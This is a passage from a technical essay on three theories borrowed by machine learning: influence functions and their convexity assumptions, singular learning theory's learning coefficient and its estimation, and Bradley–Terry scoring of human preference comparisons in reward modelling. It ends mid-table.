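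- The curvature is positive in every direction, so that *H* has an inverse and the level point in step 3 is a minimum.

A deep network can violate all three. Suppose a network predicts θ², the correct answer is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The loss has minima at θ = 1 and θ = −1, so runs that start at 0.1 and −0.1 finish 2 apart on identical data. Both predict 1 here, but two trained versions of a real network usually differ on new inputs. If training stops early, at θ = 0.5, the gradient isn't zero and the curvature is −0.5.

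Large networks also have many flat directions, because with more parameters than examples, some changes to the parameters barely affect any training prediction. The formula divides by curvature, so it multiplies the example's gradient by 100 in a direction with curvature 0.01. In a direction with negative curvature, the level point is a maximum instead of a minimum, and the division reverses the gradient's sign. An example that helps with a question can then appear to harm it.

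The common repair is *damping*, which adds a fixed positive number to the curvature in every direction. Damping of 0.1 has these effects:

| Curvature | Multiplier without damping | Multiplier with damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.1 |
| 0 | No inverse | 10 |
| −0.01 | −100 | 11.1 |
| −0.09 | −11.1 | 100 |
| −0.2 | −5 | −10 |

Damping hardly changes the multiplier in steep directions and limits it in nearly flat ones. It corrects the sign in every direction only if it exceeds the magnitude of the strongest negative curvature. If it is only slightly larger than that, the multiplier in that direction becomes huge.

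Koh and Liang tried this on a network with 2,616 parameters that recognised handwritten digits. After 500,000 steps, training still hadn't converged and the curvature wasn't positive in every direction, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 training images with the largest predicted influence, the predicted and measured changes in loss correlated at 0.86. To measure each change, they removed the image and continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps, which is an easier test than retraining from random ones.

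This result was encouraging, but it came from one small network. Statisticians in the 1980s had worked on problems with, for example, 24 observations and 10 parameters, where they could compute exact answers or study the error directly. Nobody could do that for a large network. By 2020 researchers were applying the formula to language models. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) refers readers to Koh and Liang for the proofs, which assume strict convexity.

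### The reports of fragility

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested the formula on a range of networks. The first, trained on a classic dataset of flower measurements, was small enough for its curvature to be computed exactly. The rank correlation between predicted and measured influence was 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. In a related test, widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

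The weight decay result fits the convexity explanation, because the penalty adds the same positive amount to the curvature in every direction. Damping does this too, but weight decay is part of training, so the formula and the retrained network are still based on the same loss.

Other results fit less well. For the digit image with the highest loss, the correlation fell from 0.95 in a small network to 0.24 in the much deeper ResNet-50. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, one network had a correlation of 0.67 with weight decay and 0.79 without it. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still considered the cause unclear. They sensibly started by checking the formula on models that do satisfy the convexity assumption.

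Part of the trouble was how the true effects were measured. On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million training photographs, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15. They then trained the original network for two more passes through the data without removing anything, and the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. They acknowledge that a change of that kind can hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

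### What the repaired formula estimates

Adding damping to the formula is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss for moving away from the current parameters. Damping of 1 raises the curvature from 1 to 2, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 moves the average from 3 to 2.5. The actual new average is 1.5, so the prediction is off by 1. But if someone removes the 6 and also adds a penalty of half the squared distance between θ and 3 to the loss, the minimum is at 2.4, and the prediction is off by only 0.1.

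Researchers often replace the curvature matrix as well. The curvature of a network's loss is the sum of two parts, one from how the loss curves as the network's output changes and the other from how the output curves as the parameters change. The *Gauss–Newton matrix* keeps only the first part, which can't be negative for common losses such as squared error because they are convex in the output even when they aren't convex in the parameters. In the tiny network at θ = 0.5, the two parts are 1 and −1.5, so the true curvature is −0.5 and the Gauss–Newton value is 1. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a review of the field, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) still derive the formula from strict convexity. They then substitute the damped Gauss–Newton matrix because the true curvature matrix of a trained network often has no inverse or is negative in some directions.

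Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what these repairs do to the meaning of the result. They define the *proximal Bregman response* as the parameters that minimise a sum of three terms:

- the average *Bregman divergence* between the model's new and current predictions on the training data, which for squared error is half the squared difference between them
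- minus 1/*n* of the loss on the removed example, where *n* is the number of examples
- half the damping times the squared distance from the current parameters

In words, the model should get worse at one example while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible. For squared error, the divergence uses the model's own predictions in place of the correct answers, so the current parameters are a minimum by construction until someone removes an example, even if training stopped early. For the average of 1, 2 and 6 with damping of 1, the proximal Bregman response is the 2.4 above.

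This definition also explains why the Gauss–Newton matrix is the right one to use. If the tiny network's target is its own current output of 0.25 instead of 1, the troublesome part of the curvature vanishes and the true curvature is exactly 1. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the damped Gauss–Newton formula as exact for this different object. The formula gives the exact rate at which the response begins to change, but using that rate to predict the effect of a full removal is still an approximation, as with 2.5 and 2.4.

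Bae and colleagues then split the gap between the formula and retraining from scratch into five parts. Three arise because the two compute different quantities: retraining starts from random parameters, has no penalty for moving, and continues training that had stopped early. The other two are calculation errors, from treating a curved response as a straight line and from inverting the matrix approximately. On tasks from regression to language modelling, the first three parts accounted for most of the gap. In logistic regression, where the loss was convex, all five parts were small.

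They also removed random images of handwritten digits from the training set, one at a time, and compared the changes in test loss predicted by the formula with three measured changes.

| Network | Correlation with retraining from scratch | Correlation with retraining from the trained parameters | Correlation with the proximal Bregman response | Rank correlation with the proximal Bregman response |
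|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

They removed only 20 images per network, so the correlations with retraining are rough. Random images also have smaller effects than the 100 most influential ones Koh and Liang chose, which may explain part of the difference from their correlation of 0.86. LeNet's rank correlation was only 0.52, which suggests that a few images with large effects produced much of its 0.93 correlation.

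A correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because Bae and colleagues built the target, the proximal Bregman response, to match the formula. Stronger damping makes the straight-line approximation more accurate, but it also moves the target further from retraining. The high correlations show that the formula estimates the response accurately, but not that the response is useful. Bae and colleagues argue that it is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, which is what people mostly use influence functions for. They also say that retraining is a poor standard for a partly trained network, since much of the change comes from training for longer. This seems reasonable, but only experiments can show whether the scores find the right data.

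Later researchers largely accepted the proximal Bregman response as the new target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which applied influence functions to a 52-billion-parameter model, adopts it, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates its estimates against this response instead of against retraining. Barez and colleagues present the new target as a way to avoid unrealistic assumptions, but it still requires positive damping and a loss that is convex in the network's outputs.

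### Treating training as random

Training a network twice on the same data usually gives two different networks, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. A formula therefore has no single retrained model to predict. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose predicting how removing an example changes the distribution of models that training could produce, in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*.

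The average model is only one feature of that distribution. In one small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction more than removing any other. Removing its neighbour shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A method that measures only averages would miss this increase in variation.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues recover the influence function by differentiating through training, a technique called *unrolled differentiation*. At every training step they track *r*, the sensitivity of the parameters to a reduction in one example's weight. For a single parameter with curvature *h*, step size η and example gradient *g*, the average update is:

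new *r* = (1 − η*h*) × old *r* + η*g*

If *h* is positive and the steps are small, *r* settles at *g*/*h*, which is the inverse curvature times the gradient. The sign is positive because *r* measures the effect of reducing the weight. This calculation depends only on the curvature where the run ends, so it holds however many other minima the loss has. If *h* is zero, *r* grows by η*g* at every step, and if *h* is negative, *r* grows faster and faster.

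The update also lets us interpret damping as stopping training early. With curvature 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, *r* is about 9 times the gradient after 95 steps, 63 times after 1,000 steps, and 100 times in the limit. Damping of 0.1 also gives a multiplier of about 9, so in this direction the damped formula matches a run of about 95 steps. Bae and colleagues had noted a similar resemblance between early stopping and a penalty for moving.

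The theorem covers networks with many parameters and random batches of data. It does not require convexity, but it does require the following:

- The curvature of the loss and the removed example's gradient stay within fixed bounds and don't change abruptly.
- The step sizes shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, while the sum of their squares is finite.
- The parameters and their sensitivities stay bounded during training.
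- The run converges to local minima and not to *saddle points*, where the loss is level but falls away in some direction.
- At those minima, the removed example's gradient has no component in a flat direction.
- Every curvature at the minima is either exactly zero or above some fixed positive number.
- Near the minima, an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps converges fast enough, and uniformly across starting points.

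Under these conditions, the sensitivity converges to the influence function in the curved directions, plus a component in the flat directions that the theorem does not determine. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this on concrete-strength data, the correlation between the two methods rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the undetermined component hardly affected the predictions. They also prove a related result for models whose final parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which parameters with a lower loss are exponentially more likely.

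The condition on curvature excludes some very simple networks. Suppose a network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and its loss is (*ab*)². Every point with *b* = 0 is a minimum, and the curvature there in the *b* direction is 2*a*², which approaches zero as *a* shrinks. The theorem as stated doesn't cover this loss, although a run that ends where *a* is large might behave well. The theorem also concerns the true curvature without damping, so it doesn't directly justify the damped Gauss–Newton version that most people compute.

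Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the poor results on removing single examples mostly reflect noise. Suppose the loss on a test question varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one example changes its average by 0.001. An experimenter would need about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. Comparing just one run with another would provide almost no evidence about the formula. Basu and colleagues had already suggested removing groups of examples from large datasets instead of single ones.

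### What convexity was for

Convexity was sufficient but not necessary for using the formula. It ensured several conditions the derivation needs, and later researchers found other ways to meet them.

| What the derivation needs | Classical proof | Proximal Bregman response | Distributional result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definite target | The loss has one minimum | Penalties keep the solution near the current model | The target is a distribution of models |
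| No leftover gradient | Training reaches the minimum | The model's own predictions take the place of the correct answers | Training runs long enough to settle at a local minimum |
| A usable inverse | Curvature is positive in every direction | Gauss–Newton matrix with damping | Flat directions are set aside, and the others have a minimum curvature |

Nobody knew this when the formula came into use. The proximal Bregman response came five years after Koh and Liang's 2017 paper, and the distributional result three years after that. A reader in 2017 who rejected the formula because networks aren't convex would have given up a useful calculation. Accepting it because of the proof would also have been a mistake, since the reader would have misunderstood its output. A researcher who finds a false assumption in a borrowed theory should therefore look for the step in the proof that uses it, and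 ask whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

The borrower should also check whether the weaker assumption changes what the method estimates. Neither of the later justifications guarantees a prediction of how a single model would behave if it were retrained without an example, which is what many users want to know. This gap still matters for language models. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* that deleting high-scoring examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects.

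## Check a result about unlimited data: singular learning theory

People who compute influence functions treat a network's flat directions as a nuisance and add damping to suppress them. Sumio Watanabe built singular learning theory around these directions, so it drops the assumption of classical statistics that there are none, which networks violate. Instead, it assumes that learning is Bayesian and that the amount of data grows without limit.

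### Why counting parameters fails

Suppose a network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and the correct output is always six times the input. Every point on the curve *ab* = 6 is a perfect setting, including *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *a* = 1, *b* = 6. More data will help estimate the product more precisely, but no amount of data can determine *a*.

Statisticians call a model *regular* if different parameters always give different predictions and the data constrain every direction in parameter space. Any other model, including a neural network, is *singular*.

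For a regular model with *d* parameters, the loss near its minimum looks like a bowl, and a standard measure of the model's complexity is *d*/2. The loss for the network above has a curved valley instead. Counting the network's parameters gives a complexity of 1, although the data constrain only one direction.

### Measuring a valley by its volume

Watanabe replaces *d*/2 with the *learning coefficient*, written λ. It measures how fast the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε goes to zero. In that limit, the volume is proportional to ε raised to the power λ, apart from a logarithmic factor that some models need.

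With one parameter *w*, the volume is a width. If the loss is *w*², a tolerance of 0.0001 allows *w* to run from −0.01 to 0.01, a width of 0.02. If the loss is *w*⁴, the same tolerance allows −0.1 to 0.1, a width of 0.2. Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller divides the first width by 100 and the second by 10, so the coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. A direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to the coefficient.

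The curvature at the minimum isn't enough to tell all of these cases apart, because it is zero both for *w*⁴ and for an unused direction. In a regular model every direction behaves like *w*², so the coefficient is the classical *d*/2. The network with *ab* = 6 has a coefficient of 1/2.

Researchers who study a trained network use the *local learning coefficient*, which counts only parameters near the trained ones, so they have to decide what "near" means. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that the coefficient of a region is the smallest coefficient of any point in it, so a larger radius can give a lower value.

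### The trade-off between accuracy and simplicity

A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, a distribution over parameters, and reweights each setting by how well it predicts the data. The result is the *posterior*. After *n* examples, a setting with average loss *L* has its weight multiplied by e^(−*nL*), so only settings within about 1/*n* of a valley's minimum contribute much to that valley's total. Their volume is roughly (1/*n*)^λ. Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives the valley's *free energy*:

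free energy ≈ *n* × loss + λ × log *n*

The valley with the lowest free energy gets most of the posterior probability. Suppose one solution is simple and another is more accurate, with a loss 0.001 lower and a learning coefficient 5 higher.

| Examples | Cost of the simple solution's extra loss | Cost of the accurate solution's extra complexity | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | about 46 | Simple |
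| 100,000 | 100 | about 58 | Accurate |

The switch comes at about 54,500 examples. Between two solutions with equal loss, the one with the lower coefficient gains ground as *n* grows.

### What the limit leaves out

The formula omits terms that stop mattering as *n* goes to infinity, including a constant for each valley that depends on its width and on the prior. Suppose the simple solution's valley is also twice as wide as the other's in each of 1,000 directions, which is few for a modern network. This makes its volume 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as large, which lowers its free energy by about 693 at every *n*. The switch then comes at about 760,000 examples instead of 54,500, although neither coefficient has changed.

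The coefficient can also describe a scale that no dataset reaches. If the loss is *w*⁴ + 0.0001*w*², the true coefficient is 1/2 because the second term dominates close enough to zero. But it does so only at tolerances below about 0.00000001. A learner with a million examples is sensitive to tolerances of about a millionth, where the loss behaves as if the coefficient were 1/4.

Dmitry Vaintrob makes both objections in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts that the theory is exact for large enough *n*, but argues that at finite *n* the error could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. The theorem gives no value of *n* above which a user can trust the formula for a given network.

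Developers also train networks with stochastic gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating. It starts at a random point and repeatedly moves downhill on the loss, estimating the slope from a few examples at a time. The formula describes how the posterior changes as the dataset grows, but a training run may use one fixed dataset throughout, and the formula has no term for the number of training steps. Gradient descent might also never reach the favoured valley, because its steps don't depend on the volumes of valleys it hasn't visited.

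*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) calls it a hypothesis, not a theorem, that gradient training finds the solutions the posterior favours. There is some evidence for it in small autoencoders, which are networks that compress and reconstruct their input. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which both Bayesian learning and gradient descent jumped between ways of encoding the data in these networks. The estimated coefficient also jumped in both cases.

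### The dispute over generalisation

Some enthusiasts hoped that the theory would explain why networks *generalise* (do well on examples they haven't seen). A network with 500,000 parameters can learn from 50,000 images of digits and then classify new ones correctly, while a polynomial with as many free parameters would normally do badly. They proposed that the posterior favours low learning coefficients, that low learning coefficients mean simple functions, and that simple functions generalise.

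Joar Skalse rejected this explanation in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). His first objection is that classical theory already explains why any well-behaved learner generalises with unlimited data, so the puzzle is about limited data, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

He also denies that a low coefficient means a simple function. The coefficient depends on how a model encodes a function in its parameters, and a designer can choose the encoding. For example, replacing a parameter *w* with *v*² turns a loss of *w*² into *v*⁴ and halves the coefficient without changing the best function. Skalse's own example is a polynomial with redundant parameters, arranged so that, on his account, the theory favours complicated solutions. Explaining generalisation therefore requires an extra premise, that networks happen to encode simple functions in many ways. He thinks this premise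 is probably true, but that anyone who accepts it no longer needs singular learning theory.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and one of the theory's main proponents in AI research, conceded much of this in the comments on Skalse's post. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, subject to doubts about the infinite-data limit and about gradient descent. But he agreed that it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, and accepted that some introductions to the theory had given readers the wrong impression.

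Murfet replied that the coefficient measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter setting within a given model, and was never meant to measure how simple a function is in the abstract. He thought the theory was useful for understanding sudden changes during training, and Skalse agreed that it might help there.

Skalse doesn't object to the Bayesian assumption, because he thinks gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling. Another commenter thinks the difference between the two is important, and notes that networks trained on modular arithmetic sometimes memorise their examples even though a general solution is available.

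Researchers can still test the more modest claim that changes in the coefficient reveal changes inside a network. They can do this without settling why networks generalise, but they first need a way to measure the coefficient.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can calculate the exact coefficient of a large language model. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate it by moving the parameters around at random and observing how much the loss rises:

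1. Start from the trained parameters and record the loss.
2. Take many small steps. Each step combines a move downhill on a small batch of data, a pull back towards the trained parameters, and random noise.
3. Average the loss over the later steps and subtract the starting loss.
4. Multiply the difference by *n*/log *n*.

In a wide valley, the random walk can go far without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. With 10,000 examples, *n*/log *n* is about 1,086. If the loss is *w*² and the walk works perfectly without any pull, the loss rises by 0.00046 on average, and multiplying that by 1,086 gives 0.5. For *w*⁴, the average rise is 0.00023 and the estimate is 0.25, and both estimates are correct.

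The pull keeps the walk in the valley under study, but it biases the estimate. In the *w*² example, a pull of strength 100 lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.48. A pull of strength 1,000,000 lowers it to 0.001, because the walk then stays so close to the start that the loss hardly affects it.

The estimator was accurate where researchers could check it. Mathematicians know the exact coefficients of *deep linear networks*, which only multiply their input by several matrices in a row. Lau and colleagues' estimates closely matched those values in networks with up to 100 million parameters.

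That success currently has no theoretical explanation. Most proofs that such random walks sample the right distribution assume a limit on how fast the slope of the loss can grow. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate this assumption. Another theorem shows that the estimator is unbiased, but only as *n* goes to infinity and if the sampling is perfect. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore compared five sampling methods on networks with known coefficients, and a method that adapts its step size to each parameter did best.

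For language models, the only checks are indirect. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a network in a wide valley should tolerate coarser rounding of its parameters. They tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies (*checkpoints*) from throughout training. For models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, they found the coarsest rounding that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Over a large range of checkpoints, the number of rounding levels a model needed rose linearly with its estimated coefficient (*R*² = 0.98).

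This is good evidence that the estimates carry information about whole models. However, both quantities rise during training, which makes a close fit easier to get. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

### Stages of training in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimate while training two small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They marked a boundary wherever the estimate levelled off, then looked for differences in what the network did before and after it.

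The first network was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The curve divided its training into five stages:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which word fragments tend to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common longer sequences and began to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Components that look back at the previous fragment began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | *Induction heads* formed, which continue a sequence the model has seen earlier in the text |
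| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The second network, with about 50,000 parameters, had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned to ignore the examples, then learned to use them, and later became worse at handling unusually large inputs. As a baseline, Hoogland and colleagues also computed statistics of the loss's curvature for this network, but these didn't show the same clear boundaries.

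This result is useful because the coefficient pointed to changes without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. But it isn't a confirmed prediction, because Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries first and then searched for matching changes. A network changes in so many ways that such a search has a good chance of finding something. Similar boundaries did appear when they repeated the training from other random starting points.

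The theory also fits only part of the curve. In the standard account, the posterior moves to solutions with lower loss and higher coefficients, as in the case with 100,000 examples. But the estimated coefficient fell during the language model's third stage and during the other network's third and fourth. The formula allows a fall, since a lower coefficient at the same loss reduces the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full explanation is still missing. They also applied the estimator throughout training, although the coefficient is defined only at a minimum.

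### Using the coefficient to choose what a network learns

Wang and Murfet tested something closer to a prediction. They trained transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested, but left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in a wrong order, such as "))((". A network could get a perfect score in training either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the two counts were equal. On the strings left out of training, a network scores near 1 if it learned to check nesting and near 0 if it learned to compare counts.

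According to the free energy formula, raising the coefficient of one rule should push training towards the other. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training string affected both coefficients and found that "almost nested" strings, which are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, raised the coefficient of the nesting rule. They added more of these strings and trained 100 new networks, all of which learned to count. Their average score on the excluded strings was 0.004, compared with 0.310 for networks trained on the original data.

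The result is more impressive because people could easily guess the opposite. A teacher, for example, might add near misses to make pupils check the nesting more carefully.

The reverse experiment worked less well. Wang and Murfet added strings meant to raise the coefficient of the counting rule, but the average score rose only to 0.497. That coefficient fell instead, and the score rose because the nesting rule's coefficient fell further. They suggest that their calculation, which assumes tiny changes to the data, may not hold for changes of this size.

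### The comparison in Pythia-1B

Neither experiment shows whether the coefficient can identify the important parts of a real language model. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested this on Pythia-1B. They studied 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 other blocks) at all 154 released checkpoints. The model's task was to supply the right closing bracket in strings with up to four types of bracket.

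They first identified 26 components that carry out the task, using interventions such as activation patching but no information about the shape of the loss. They then measured two properties of each component at every checkpoint. Its *causal effect* was how much the model's predictions changed when they set the component's output to zero. Its *total curvature* was the sum of the curvatures over all its parameter directions. This sum determines the coefficient estimate when the sampler stays close to the trained parameters.

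Changes in curvature between consecutive checkpoints correlated with changes in causal effect. The median partial rank correlation was 0.51, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The same statistic for the levels of curvature and causal effect was only 0.15.

Most of the 0.51 correlation came from a trend that the whole model shared. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's causal effect with the median over all components, the correlation was still 0.50. A rise in one component's curvature therefore probably means that components in general are becoming more important, but it is weak evidence about that component in particular.

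They compared two other quantities in the same way. One counts the directions that the data constrain, which is closer to what the learning coefficient means. The other measures how much the predictions change when the experimenter scales the component's output slightly.

| Quantity | Correlation with changes in the component's own effect | Correlation with changes in the median effect |
|---|---|---|
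| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Number of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The count is more specific to each component, but for the 26 components that carry out the task, where it would be most useful, its correlation with their own effects was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grow more important along directions that are already constrained. If the curvature in such a direction rises from 1 to 4, the total goes up but the count stays the same.

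Sensitivity to scaling did far better and requires no singular learning theory. Because it is a mild version of the same intervention, close agreement is unsurprising, and it makes a demanding baseline. After Ji and colleagues adjusted for it, the correlation for total curvature fell from 0.51 to 0.07.

The features that distinguish singular learning theory from ordinary curvature also contributed little. The theory is especially suited to directions that behave like *w*⁴, but near the trained parameters the correction for such effects was typically 0.032% of the estimate. The learning coefficient is the value that a count of constrained directions approaches as data grows without limit. When Ji and colleagues simulated more data, this count was still rising at every scale they could examine, because the model has directions of every degree of steepness, with no gap between the constrained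 and the free.

At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by their coefficient estimates gave much the same order as ranking them by their causal effects, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.16 on brackets in natural text, although Ji and colleagues hadn't identified the responsible components there and had only 177 positions to score. These results come from one model and essentially one artificial task.

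### How far the sampler moves

For these measurements, Ji and colleagues kept every sample in a region where the model's predictions barely change, because the usual random walk had failed. They had run it with standard settings on five components and on the whole model, at four checkpoints, with two walks for each combination. The median walk moved the weights by about 3 or 7 times their typical size, depending on the step size. None of the 48 walks ended where the model still made the same predictions.

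With the smaller steps, nearly all the estimates were negative. The median was −172 in one setting and −544 in another. A learning coefficient can't be negative, because the volume of a valley can't grow as the tolerance shrinks. The walk was training the model further instead of exploring its valley. It had travelled so far that its small downhill moves reached parameters with a lower loss on the test strings than the trained ones.

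A stronger pull doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the weights within 5% of their typical size would require a pull about 7,000 times stronger than the standard setting. The loss would then have almost no influence on the walk, as in the *w*² example with a pull of 1,000,000.

This doesn't refute the earlier estimates. Hoogland and colleagues studied much smaller networks and report stable results with a strong enough pull, and Urdshals and colleagues used a different sampler on whole models. But if the walk leaves the valley, the estimate measures how the loss responds to large random changes in the weights. It can still follow the course of training, but the theorem about the learning coefficient no longer applies to it. Researchers can check whether the walk left the valley by measuring how far the weights moved and whether the predictions stayed the same, and they can report both with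 the estimate.

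## Check that the statistical model is right: Bradley–Terry scores from human comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model, the most widely used of the six borrowings, is *misspecified*, meaning that its assumed form doesn't include the process that produced the data. It assumes that judges share one set of values and differ only by chance. More data brings singular learning theory closer to the limit its theorem describes, but with a misspecified model it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong answer.

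### The formula and the loss

The model gives each option a score. If *d* is A's score minus B's, then

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one item to another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 gives each item a 50% chance, a gap of 2 gives the higher-scored item 88%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. Adding 10 to every score therefore doesn't change these probabilities.

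To train a reward model, developers show judges two answers to a prompt and record which one they prefer. The loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the judge's choice. This equals log(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is now the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

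Minimising this loss is a form of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose an answer's score is 0.5 for every hundred words, minus 2 for every factual error. If A is a hundred words longer than B and has one more error, the gap is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and judges should choose A 18% of the time. This probability depends only on the differences between the two answers' features, so developers can find the weights by running logistic regression on those differences, without a constant term. In a modern reward model, a neural network replaces this weighted sum, and the loss is no longer convex in the parameters.

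Estimating scores is also harder for the network than it was for the original model. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, uses the formula in the classical way. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) reports that it estimated one score for each of 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in a single comparison, which is far too little data to estimate its score directly, so the network has to infer the score from how similar answers fared. Sun and colleagues prove that the network's estimates approach the true score differences as comparisons accumulate, assuming that true scores exist, vary smoothly and produce choices according to the formula.

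### From psychology to language models

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a judge's impression of each option fluctuates around a fixed value, and that the judge picks whichever option seems better at that moment. He assumed that the fluctuations follow a bell curve. Replacing the bell curve with a slightly different one, the Gumbel distribution, gives the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from axioms about choice. In his version, people choose each option with a probability proportional to its value, so they choose an option worth 3 over an option worth 1 three times out of four. The Bradley–Terry score is the logarithm of that value.

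Luce's theory was about individuals, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) note in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. When Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human comparisons in 2017, they used Luce's rule to justify the formula. Other teams soon applied the formula to language models that summarise text or follow instructions, fitting one set of scores to the choices of many people.

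In 2023, *direct preference optimization* removed the separate reward model but kept the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers usually train a language model to earn high scores while penalising it for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal solution, each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Direct preference optimization solves this equation for the score, which equals β times the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made the answer, plus a constant that cancels when two answers are compared. The language model can therefore act as its own reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists seven common training methods and classifies four as relying on Bradley–Terry.

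Developers no longer rely only on human comparisons. For mathematics and code, they can reward answers that pass a proof checker or a set of tests, which requires no theory of choice. They can also have a language model judge answers by written principles. If that model compares answers in pairs, developers can fit the Bradley–Terry formula to its choices, which raises the same questions about what the scores mean. Bradley–Terry therefore matters most for qualities that no program can check, such as tact or clarity.

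### What the scores assume

A reward model's scores measure how good people think the answers are only if three conditions hold:

- **One scale.** Each answer has a fixed value, and a gap of 1 has the same effect on choices for every pair.
- **No cycles.** If judges tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they also tend to prefer A to C.
- **One population.** Judges share the same values, and their disagreements are random.

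Developers can test these conditions because the formula makes odds multiply. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 in both cases, so A should beat C with odds of 49 to 9, or about 84% of the time. If A beats C only 70% of the time, no set of scores can fit all three results.

### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. To fit each result, the winner's score must be about 0.85 higher than the loser's. But the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero, and these add up to 2.54.

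Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the options equal scores. With equal scores, the model predicts that each option wins half of its comparisons. This matches the data, because each option wins 70% against one rival and 30% against the other. The gradient of the loss is therefore zero at equal scores, and since the loss is convex in the scores, this is the minimum. The fitted model predicts 0.5 for every pair, so its average log loss is 0.69, while predicting each pair's observed win rate would give 0.61.

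Pooled comparisons can form a cycle even when every judge is consistent. If a third of the judges rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Raheja and Pochhi note that cycles also occur when different qualities decide different comparisons.

*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids the problem by not using scores. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. Here, that means giving each answer a third of the time. Equal scores would instead leave the language model's starting mixture unchanged, which is a fairly harmless failure.

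### When judges want different things

Disagreement between groups can do more damage. Suppose 60% of judges favour A by 2 points and 40% favour B by 4.

| | Gap, A minus B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| First group (60%) | +2 | 0.881 |
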